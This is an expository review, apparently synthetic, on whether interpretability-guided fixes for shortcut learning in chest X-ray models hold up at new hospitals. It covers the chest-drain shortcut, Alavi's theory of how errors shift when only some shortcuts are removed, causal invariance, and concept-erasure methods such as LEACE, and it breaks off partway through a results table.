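# Whether interpretability-guided fixes survive deployment at unseen sites

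## Shortcuts, fixes and new hospitals: the background

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct label in a model's training data but may not predict it elsewhere. Many of the best-studied cases come from medical imaging, because hospitals' routines leave traces on their images. When researchers find that a model relies on such a trace, they often try to remove the dependence, and some use interpretability tools (methods for examining what drives a model's output) to find the cue and target the repair. Whether the repaired model then works at a hospital whose data was not used to develop it is a separate question, and harder to test.

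### The chest drain

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain shows up clearly on a radiograph and marks a patient who has already been diagnosed. A model trained on ordinary hospital images can therefore score well by detecting drains. The core feature, the evidence that should decide the prediction, is the collapsed lung, which can be far harder to see than the drain.

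In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. The team then compared cases with and without drains by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.94 on pneumothorax with drains and 0.77 without. Its overall AUROC was 0.87, but four in five of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so that figure mostly reflected performance on patients already under treatment rather than on untreated patients, whose lives a missed diagnosis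 endangers.

The shortcut may not explain the whole gap. Even radiologists easily miss small untreated pneumothoraces, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the difference. Results for other models vary. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues (2022) found that performance fell on both the NIH images and a Stanford collection when they excluded images with drains. They also mention pen marks on skin lesions and patient position in COVID-19 detection as similar cues. But in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) found no such loss in a commercial system trained on 124 separately labelled findings, including drains. Their test images came from the same population as the training images, so the result is limited evidence about performance at other hospitals.

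An internal test uses held-out data from the sites that supplied the training data. An external test uses data from a site that supplied no training data and played no part in choosing the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in its training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the network learned position instead of shape. It passed every test that kept this arrangement but did no better than chance when the arrangement changed. When several rules fit the same data equally well, further tests on that kind of data can't show which one the network learned.

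### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the shortcut was the hospital itself rather than an object a radiologist can point to, such as a drain. The team gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana University network, and trained image-recognition networks to detect pneumonia. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

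A network trained at the NIH scored an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error were wide. A third network, trained on data from both the NIH and Mount Sinai, scored 0.931 on the pooled test patients from those two systems, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on the NIH patients when each group was tested separately. It scored 0.815 in Indiana.

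A model can score higher on pooled data from two hospitals than on either hospital's data alone if it ranks patients by hospital. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the negative images came from the NIH, so a random pair of one positive and one negative usually contains a Mount Sinai patient and an NIH patient. Ranking the Mount Sinai patient as the sick one is correct for nearly three quarters of all pairs. In most of the remaining pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so the rule has to guess. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which doesn't use the images, and it had an AUC of 0.861.

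A classifier trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Within Mount Sinai, another classifier distinguished portable radiographs taken in inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two units used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images in inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand afterwards.

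To show that detecting the hospital was useful because disease rates differed, the team built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, internal test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
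| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly hospital and disease were linked, the higher the network scored on the internal test. This advantage disappeared in Indiana, where scores were if anything lower than with balanced rates, although the intervals overlap. Balancing the rates is a simple fix, but it cut the internal score from 0.899 to 0.739, so anyone judging it by that test would have rejected it.

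Zech and colleagues also point out that external tests can miss some shortcuts. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that merely detects drains may score well at a new hospital and still be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis have no drain yet. A good average score at a new hospital therefore doesn't show that the model works on drain-free cases, which have to be checked separately.

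### How researchers name a shortcut

The most familiar tool is the attribution map (or saliency map), a picture of which parts of an input influenced a prediction. Zech and colleagues made such maps for the network that identified hospitals, and the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The token was a real cue, but cropping it out would probably have achieved little because it was one of many. In a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions in an average image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

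Other tools are used to examine the model's internals. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal features to test what information they hold. If a probe can detect a drain from the features, they contain that information, but the model may not use it. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to successive layers of a model pretrained on medical images and text, and trained them to detect pneumothorax. The probes' confidence began to differ between images with and without drains only in the later layers, which is consistent with earlier findings about small, localised cues. The final probe scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner's. However, the drain labels were unreliable. Three of the five images the team inspected were labelled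 "no drain" although a drain was visible.

A concept direction represents the shortcut as a direction in the model's feature space. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. Researchers collect images with and without the artefact, record the model's internal activations on both groups, and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The classifier's weights form a vector **h**, and for any new image with activations **a**, the product **h** · **a** scores how strongly the artefact is present. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and fit the vector again. Pahde and colleagues warn that a vector fitted only to separate the two groups can pick up distractors in the data, and they prefer a variant that estimates the artefact's own signal.

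This method requires someone to suspect the artefact first, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used without a prior suspicion. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activations as a few active units, called latents. Researchers then try to give each latent a meaning by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The most direct way to check a suspected artefact, however it was found, is to paint the drain out of the image, leave the rest alone and see whether the prediction changes. This check is less reliable if the edit alters more than the drain.

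### Where a fix can act

A fix is any change to data, training or internal features meant to end a model's dependence on a named shortcut. The earliest place to intervene is the data, where developers can rebalance the training set so that drains are equally common in images with and without disease, or supply richer labels. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (2021) describes an algorithm that learned from outlines of the lung's detached lining as well as yes-or-no labels. The outlines direct training towards the disease itself.

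A fix can also be a training penalty. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the shortcut from the model's features, and the training procedure penalises the model whenever that network succeeds. Feature intervention changes the features directly by removing, reducing or adding a direction or latent inside a model, during training or use. One version, concept erasure, changes the features so that a chosen class of classifiers can no longer predict a concept from them. A safety patch is a feature intervention that developers apply to a language model to stop an unwanted behaviour.

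Researchers can also leave the features alone and retrain only the last layer, which turns features into a prediction, on a small balanced set. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, adjusted only the finished model's scores. Their standard network had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together and 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images where they did not. They then recalibrated the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if both groups had the same rate of disease, and the AUROC was 0.73 on both kinds of image. The features had not changed, so the network must already have held usable evidence of disease. To use the method in practice, someone has to know whether each new patient has a drain. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images.

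Only some of these fixes are interpretability-guided, meaning that an attribution map, a direction, a latent or a similar tool supplies the target. One example is Reveal2Revise, the framework that Pahde and colleagues extend, which reveals the shortcut, builds an internal model of it, revises the network and evaluates it again. Many other fixes need only a list of known attributes, such as sex, age or scanner type. A radiologist found the drain shortcut without such a tool, by reading through errors. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician told an AI coding agent that drains might mislead the model. The agent trained a drain detector to fill in the missing labels, balanced the data and added adversarial training.

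The removal step is often identical in both cases, so tests of attribute-based fixes are also evidence about interpretability-guided ones, although they don't show whether the interpretability tool identified the right cue. Attribute lists can also be inadequate because hospital records often do not contain the grouping that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes this problem for GroupDRO, the standard method for improving a model's worst-performing group, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

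### What else changes at a new site

The link between a shortcut and the label can differ between hospitals. If a hospital takes its images before treatment, few of its pneumothorax images will show a chest drain, and a model that relies on drains will miss many of the cases. Hospitals usually differ in several other ways at the same time. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sets out a widely used classification of these mismatches between development data and the data found in clinical practice.

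Images look different between hospitals because scanners and their processing software vary, and sometimes because the disease itself looks different. Public chest X-ray collections carry acquisition "fingerprints" that a classifier may readily learn, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The patient mix and the prevalence of disease also change. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), 36 of 78 test cases at Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Emory's patients were also younger.

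A change in prevalence can look like a change in the quality of the model. When Zech's NIH-trained network was set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, 1.5% of its alarms were correct at the NIH and 40% at Mount Sinai, because pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was lower there. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) notes that a shift in prevalence calls for rechecking calibration, the decision threshold and the choice of performance measure.

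Labelling practice also differs between hospitals. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two systems used. Which of these changes hurts performance most depends on the hospitals involved. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) examined models that outline structures in images. In one experiment, annotation practice contributed two to three times as much to the change in performance as image acquisition did, while in another, acquisition contributed more. A fix for drains addresses the drain's link to the label, but may not address any of the other changes.

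### Four possible outcomes

A fix that ends a model's dependence on drains may hold at a new hospital, meaning that the model detects drain-free pneumothorax better than the unrepaired version did, without doing worse on any other group of patients. Zhao and colleagues report that AUROC on images without drains rose from 0.873 to 0.963 on the external VinDr-CXR dataset and from 0.701 to 0.898 in a cohort from Nagoya. Their agent also changed other parts of the training recipe, so the weaker drain cue may not explain all of the improvement.

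The errors may instead relocate, meaning that the model depends less on the named shortcut but makes more errors because of another. Air under the skin and broken ribs also accompany pneumothorax, and retraining could make the model rely more on either. An average score can hide this, so researchers check worst-group accuracy or a fairness gap. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, usually the one where relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A fairness gap is the difference in a chosen error rate between two groups of patients.

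A fix can also destroy useful signal. Pahde and colleagues give the example of skin cancer, where a network may encode typical lesion colours together with natural variation in skin tone, so erasing one damages the other. A lower internal score is weak evidence of such damage, because the score also drops when a shortcut stops helping, as it did in Zech's balanced cohort. A lower score on cases where the shortcut never helped, such as pneumothorax without a drain, is much stronger evidence.

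The repaired model may instead ignore drains entirely but still fail because the new scanner produces unfamiliar images or the local radiologists label images differently. The unrepaired model would probably have the same problem, so an external test of a fix has to run both models on the same patients.

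## Theory: what happens when only some shortcuts are removed

Hospital images usually contain several shortcuts at once, and a fix can only address the ones that someone has found. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses an exactly solvable linear model to work out how errors shift when only some shortcuts are removed. In this model, a fix that works as intended can still make predictions worse for some patients.

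### One core feature, several shortcuts

Every case in Alavi's model has one core feature and several shortcuts, and each of these cues points to one of two equally common labels. Among cases with the same label, the cues are independent. A cue that agrees with the label in a fraction u of the training cases has a salience of log(u/(1 − u)), the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right, so a cue that is right half the time has a salience of 0. Logistic regression with unlimited data learns to add up the cues, weighting each by its salience.

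Developers fix the model by editing its training images. They set a shortcut at random without changing the label, for example by painting drains into or out of images. The shortcut then agrees with the label only half the time, and the retrained model gives it no weight. Alavi calls such a shortcut "covered". When the core feature agrees with the label, the model's margin is the core feature's salience, plus the saliences of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label, minus those of uncovered shortcuts that disagree. The model is right when the margin is positive.

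An example with invented numbers is a pneumothorax detector that uses three features. The core feature, the visible edge of the collapsed lung, is right in 90% of training cases (salience 2.197). The chest drain is right in 95% (2.944), and the use of a portable X-ray machine in 80% (1.386). For a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, imaged on the portable machine, only the drain feature is wrong. The margin is 2.197 − 2.944 + 1.386 = 0.639, so the model detects the collapse. If the developers remove the model's reliance on the machine, the margin falls to −0.747 and the model misses the collapse. If they remove its reliance on the drain instead, the model is right in every group.

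| Shortcut removed | Neither misleads | Only drain misleads | Only machine misleads | Both mislead | Accuracy, internal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 0.64 | 3.76 | −2.13 | 96.7% |
| Machine | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 | 95.0% |
| Drain | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 90.0% |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 90.0% |

The accuracy column includes the 10% of patients whose core feature misleads. In that column, the unrepaired model scores highest, and the model without the machine cue scores higher than the model without the drain cue. The ranking would change at a new hospital that takes its images before treatment, where no patient with a collapsed lung has a drain. If the other cues behave as before, the model without the drain cue would find 90% of the collapses there, the unrepaired model would find 72%, and the model without the machine cue would find none.

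Alavi proves that removing a shortcut makes the model go from right to wrong on a group exactly when the shortcut was helping that group and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience. Alavi also proves that the model is right in every group once the core's salience exceeds the combined salience of all remaining shortcuts. Developers therefore don't have to remove every shortcut, and the most efficient approach is to start with the most salient one.

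Worst-group accuracy never falls as developers cover more shortcuts, because the worst group is always one in which every uncovered shortcut misleads the model, and its margin rises each time another is covered. But it may not rise either, and accuracy in other groups can fall. In the example, removing the machine cue raises the worst margin from −2.13 to −0.75. Accuracy in that group stays at zero, and the model now also misclassifies untreated patients imaged on the portable machine.

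### Two ways for errors to relocate

In the logistic model, removing the machine cue does not change the weight on the drain, which was already large enough to outweigh the lung edge. For some untreated patients, the machine cue happened to shift the prediction enough to make it correct. Without the cue, the model gets these patients wrong. Alavi offers this as an explanation of the "Whac-A-Mole" effect, which Li and colleagues documented in image classifiers in 2023.

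Errors can also relocate because the model actually comes to depend more on another shortcut. This can happen when the remaining cue is a proxy for the removed one, as tubing might be for the drain it is attached to. Khani and Liang (2020) studied linear regression with fewer training examples than features in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. In that setting, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and training tends to find the set with the smallest overall size.

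One of Khani and Liang's examples has three core features, each with a true weight of 2, and two shortcuts. The only training case has a value of 1 for the first core feature and both shortcuts, 0 for the other two core features, and a target of 2. The smallest solution puts a weight of 2/3 on each of the three active inputs. When they remove one shortcut, the weight on the other rises to 1. That shortcut falls as the second core feature rises, so the model's effective weight on this feature moves from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2.

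The effect was small in their experiment on real photographs, where networks predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. For people with earrings but no lipstick, accuracy was 37.0% when the network received both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs, and 33.3% with earrings alone. Khani and Liang also prove that, even when the data is balanced so that shortcut and label are unrelated, whether removing the shortcut helps also depends on how the core features vary in the test data.

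The two kinds of relocation require different checks. A developer could paint the drain out of the images and measure how much the prediction changes, both before and after the fix. Growing dependence would make the change larger after the fix. Lost support would leave it the same, even though the model now makes more errors on untreated patients. Only an accuracy test on those patients would reveal the problem.

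A chart of relative importance can also mislead, because a shortcut's share can rise while its weight relative to the core stays the same. Alavi analyses a second version of the model, for noiseless data, in which training converges on the boundary with the widest margin. In a simulation, covering one shortcut raised another's share of the total weight from 0.467 to 0.548, but the core's share rose by the same factor. Shortcuts matter in this version even though the core is never wrong. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) had shown in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that ordinary training can make a linear classifier depend on a background cue even when the object's shape alone identifies every example.

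### Edits that damage the core

An edit that paints out a drain may also erase the edge of the lung. If the image keeps its "pneumothorax" label, the model learns that the core feature is less reliable than it is. Alavi asks what fraction δ of these bad edits a fix can tolerate. In the logistic model the limit is

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where p is how often the core agrees with the label, R is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a salience back into a frequency.

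In the pneumothorax example, once the drain is covered, σ(R) is 0.8 and the limit is (0.9 − 0.8)/0.8, or 12.5%. At that limit, bad edits have reduced the core's agreement with the label from 90% to 80%, the same as the portable machine's. The limit is 50% when both shortcuts are covered. When only the machine is covered, there is no tolerance for bad edits, because the drain already outweighs the core.

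If a fraction π of training cases are ill, class imbalance reduces the rarer class's margin by |log(π/(1 − π))|. With the drain covered, the example's smallest margin is 0.81, which is lost when fewer than about 31% of training cases are ill. Many medical datasets have far fewer positive cases than that, although lowering the decision threshold would recover the margin. Fixes can be even more fragile when the data are noiseless. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases, a single bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, although sufficiently strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) prevented this.

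Alavi also derives a certificate, an upper bound on a finished model's error that applies to any architecture. The bound is the sum of the error on fresh labelled data, the highest rate at which any one type of edit changes the prediction, and allowances for sampling error. A separate audit of accepted edits corrects this sum for any bad edits among them.

The certificate covers only the kinds of edit on the developers' list, applied one at a time to data like their own. It does not cover an undiscovered shortcut, a new scanner, or two shortcuts that mislead the model together. In one simulation, two edits applied separately changed 24% and 19.5% of predictions, but the model was wrong in every case where both shortcuts misled it. The proof also assumes that the checker accepts edits without regard to the image's content. When Alavi simulated a checker that rejected 90% of the valid edits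 that changed a prediction, the bound failed in 98% of trials.

### Tests on deep networks

Real networks are not linear, so Alavi tested the predictions on images with artificial shortcuts. In one experiment, networks were trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs. Each photograph had a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. The animal itself supported only about 73% accuracy, so every shortcut was stronger than the core, and in that case the theory predicts that only full coverage will work. The unrepaired network scored 99.2% on an internal test and 0% in its worst group. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with one shortcut covered, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. Covering all four lowered internal accuracy to 73.0%.

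Alavi compared every group before and after each additional shortcut was covered, 512 comparisons in all. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes went in the predicted direction. Covering a helpful shortcut while a misleading one remained lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. The one prediction that failed was that groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already would be unaffected. Their accuracy fell by 8.5 points, mostly when the last shortcut was covered, because helpful shortcuts had been helping the model classify images in which the animal was hard to recognise.

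The networks showed both kinds of relocation. Uncovered shortcuts had an average measured salience of 5.50 before any fix and 5.27 afterwards, which fits the account of lost support. In one of the five runs, however, the network barely used the grating at first: randomising it moved the output by 0.08, compared with 2.97 once the other three shortcuts were covered. The scale of the outputs varies between runs, but a change of that size is hard to explain unless the network came to depend more on the grating.

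A second experiment used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. The networks had been pretrained on a large image collection, and the bird was a stronger cue than either shortcut.

| Shortcut removed | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
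| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Each partial fix made one group worse and greatly improved the worst group, as the theory predicts. But with the measured saliences, the rule predicts no group-wide failures, so the experiment supports the predicted direction of the effects but not their size. With only the background covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped in the wrong kind of bird. Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10% bad edits, and reached a more accurate figure of 3% only afterwards, by accounting for the small share of waterbirds.

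When Alavi put eight shortcuts into the cat and dog images, changing any one of them rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs, whereas a test that measured shifts in the underlying score found all eight. Painting out a drain and watching for a different diagnosis could miss a shortcut for the same reason. Covering four of the eight did not protect against the other four, and accuracy fell by 42.4 points in groups where only the uncovered four were misleading.

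These experiments used exact edits, which were possible because Alavi had assembled the images from separate layers. Radiographs don't come in layers, so developers would usually need an image generator to edit them. On the bird images, a version of the method that proposed the shortcuts itself reached a worst-group accuracy of 98.0% with exact edits and 78.9% with generated ones, which often left the shortcut in place.

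### What training data cannot reveal

So far the developers have known which cue is the core. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that developers can't learn this from images and labels alone. Suppose that in a pooled dataset cue A agrees with the label 75% of the time and cue B 85% of the time, independently. A might be the stable feature, agreeing with the label 75% of the time at both hospitals that supplied the data, while B agrees 80% of the time at one and 90% at the other. Or B might be stable at 85%, while A agrees 80% of the time at one hospital and 70% at the other. If the hospitals contribute equally, both accounts produce the same pooled data, so no training method can tell them apart. Alavi adds that on cases where the cues conflict, any classifier's accuracies under the two accounts sum to 100%.

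Lin and colleagues built both situations from images of coloured digits and reversed the unstable cue at test time. Ordinary training scored 14.5% when shape was the stable feature and 80.1% when colour was. A method that tries to infer the hidden groups from the data scored 67.2% when shape was stable but 17.8% when colour was, because its built-in assumptions suited only the first dataset. A method given the true group labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

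Knowing which hospital supplied each image can therefore help, but only if the shortcut's link to the label differs between the training hospitals. If they all treat pneumothorax with drains at the same stage, hospital labels don't help identify drains as a shortcut. An interpretability tool can show that a model uses a cue, but deciding that the cue is a shortcut requires medical knowledge or data collected elsewhere. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) makes the same point about every method for reducing bias, and notes that medical imaging tasks vary too much in their causal structure for one standard set of methods to suit them all.

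### The causal assumptions behind invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines precisely what a complete fix should achieve. Let X(z) be the image a patient would have had if the shortcut had taken the value z with everything else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For a pneumothorax detector, this means the prediction must be the same with and without the drain.

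Developers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drain, so they have to enforce a statistical consequence of the definition instead. Veitch and colleagues show that the right consequence to enforce depends on what causes what. If the disease causes the appearance of the image, scores should have the same distribution with and without drains among ill patients, and likewise among healthy ones. If the image causes the label and a hidden common factor links the label and the shortcut, scores should have the same distribution with and without the shortcut across all patients. Enforcing this second condition would harm a pneumothorax detector, because patients with drains are far more often ill. In tests on product reviews, penalizing violations of the wrong condition made a language model more sensitive to the shortcut than using no penalty did.

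The causal direction is unclear for radiographs, because disease causes the image but the label often comes from a radiologist who has read that image. Even the correct condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy it and still respond to the drain.

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the best invariant predictor on the training data is also the best invariant predictor at the new site. The causal structure and the overall rate of each label must be the same in both settings, and only the non-causal link between shortcut and label may change. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this predictor will be accurate.

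### Assumptions that hospitals break

The assumption that cues are independent will probably fail first. Doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see, so the drain and the core feature are related even among ill patients. Veitch and colleagues' method then discards more information than it should, and Alavi's saliences can no longer simply be added. Label rates also differ between sites, as they did between Mount Sinai and the NIH in Zech's data.

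The core feature may not be stable either. Its appearance changes if one hospital diagnoses patients later, when the disease is more advanced, and its link to the label changes if radiologists apply different criteria. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes both problems for chest X-rays. Nagarajan and colleagues assume a stable core mainly to give the model an easy task, and point out that failures are easier to produce without that assumption. According to *No Fair Lunch* (2023), it is unclear whether any general method short of collecting better data can correct for unfair differences in how a disease appears. The paper adds that hidden differences of this kind may explain some failures of bias mitigation.

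Several assumptions can fail together. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions on cases from 17 sites in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. In separate tests, the team found changes in the patients, in the conditions diagnosed among patients of the same age and sex, and in the images of patients with the same age, sex and condition. A similar problem arose within one Boston hospital, where a model developed on general intensive care patients had a 1-point accuracy gap between the sexes, which widened to 2.7 points in the cardiac units.

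## Concept erasure: what is removed, and for which data

Concept erasure edits the features that a trained network computes from images, often just before the last layer, whereas the fixes in Alavi's model edit the training images themselves. Developers need images labelled for the concept, such as drain or no drain, but they don't need an image editor or have to change the main network. The method has an exact mathematical guarantee for the data used to fit the eraser.

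### Three ways to erase a direction

The simplest eraser starts from two averages: the mean features of images with drains and the mean features of images without. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction that points from "no drain" to "drain". If **u** is that direction scaled to length 1, the eraser replaces every feature vector **x** with

**x**′ = **x** − (**u** · **x**)**u**.

This deletes the part of **x** that lies along **u** and keeps everything perpendicular to it. Both groups then have the same mean.

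In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) find the directions with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats on what is left until no classifier beats guessing the more common class. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

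Many rounds may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single mean-difference projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as those 35 rounds and changed the other relations between words less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the eraser that meets the guarantee with the smallest possible change to the features, measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

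r(**x**) = **x** − W⁺PW(**x** − **μ**),

where **μ** is the mean feature vector, W is a "whitening" matrix that makes the features uncorrelated with equal variance, P projects onto the concept's direction in those whitened coordinates, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The eraser thus centres and whitens **x**, isolates the part that varies with the concept, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

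For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes one dimension. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags from what remained more accurately than by always guessing the most common tag.

### What the guarantee covers

After LEACE, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual training losses. Belrose and colleagues prove that a set of features has this property exactly when every group has the same mean.

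One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean. If patients with and without drains have the same mean, the classifier's average output is the same for both groups. Variation around that average cannot lower a convex loss, so always outputting the average does at least as well as the classifier.

The eraser equalizes class means only on the data used to fit it, and the means of new cases differ slightly, even when they come from the same source. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased attributes such as smiling from the features of celebrity photographs. A linear classifier then scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the eraser, and 0.54 to 0.55 on photographs of other people. The score of 0.5 is guaranteed by construction, so a developer who tests an eraser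 with a linear probe on its fitting data will always see a success.

### A different direction at the next hospital

Suppose developers fit the mean-difference eraser at hospital A and use the model at hospital B, where the difference in means between patients with and without drains lies at an angle t to **u**. The eraser removes the part of that difference along **u** and leaves the perpendicular part, which is sin(t) times the original length. At 30 degrees, half the length remains. Because the means at B still differ after erasure, some linear classifier there can predict drains better than a constant guess.

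How well it can do depends on how widely the features vary within each group. The table assumes equal variation in all directions, with group means three standard deviations apart before erasure.

| Angle between the two hospitals' directions | Share of the difference left | Best linear AUROC for drains at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10° | 17% | 0.64 |
| 30° | 50% | 0.86 |
| 60° | 87% | 0.97 |
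| 90° | 100% | 0.98 |

The sine rule is exact for the mean-difference eraser. LEACE generally removes its direction with an oblique projection, but this projection becomes orthogonal in coordinates whitened with hospital A's data, so the rule also holds for LEACE when the angle is measured in those coordinates.

The direction can turn because hospital B uses different tubes or scanners. It can also turn when drains look identical at both hospitals. Patients with drains are more often ill, so the difference between the two groups includes some of the difference between ill and healthy patients. In a simplified version of a formula from He and colleagues,

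**d** = **c** + β**m**,

where **d** is the mean difference between images with and without drains, **c** is the change that a drain makes to the features, **m** is the change that pneumothorax makes, and β is the rate of pneumothorax among images with drains minus the rate among images without. At Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, which supplied their radiographs, those rates were about 88% and 11%, so β was 0.77.

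Suppose that **c** and **m** are perpendicular and equally long. At a second hospital where drains and pneumothorax are unrelated, β is 0 and the drain direction is **c**. **c** is 38 degrees from the direction erased at Dunedin, so the erasure leaves 61% of its length, even though the network and the appearance of drains are the same at both hospitals.

### Erasing part of the disease

The direction erased at Dunedin also contains part of **m**, so the eraser deletes some of the evidence of disease. In the two-direction example, only one coordinate is left. These are its values for the four kinds of patient, in units of the length of **m**:

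| | No drain | Drain |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.79 | 0.18 |

At Dunedin's rates, patients with and without drains both average about 0.09, so the eraser meets its guarantee. But a drain now lowers the model's pneumothorax score, all else equal. At the second hospital, where drains and disease are unrelated, patients with drains would score 0.61 lower on average than those without.

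Kumar and colleagues made a general version of this criticism in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). A probe trained to detect one concept can rely on features of a correlated concept, in which case deleting the features it uses removes the wrong ones. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, give the example of a probe for grassy backgrounds that detects cows' horns.

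One experiment tested several erasers on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Nine in ten birds in the training images appeared on their usual background, water or land, compared with half in the test images. Each cell below gives two accuracies, one for each type of bird.

| Eraser | Usual background | Unusual background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% | 72.4% |
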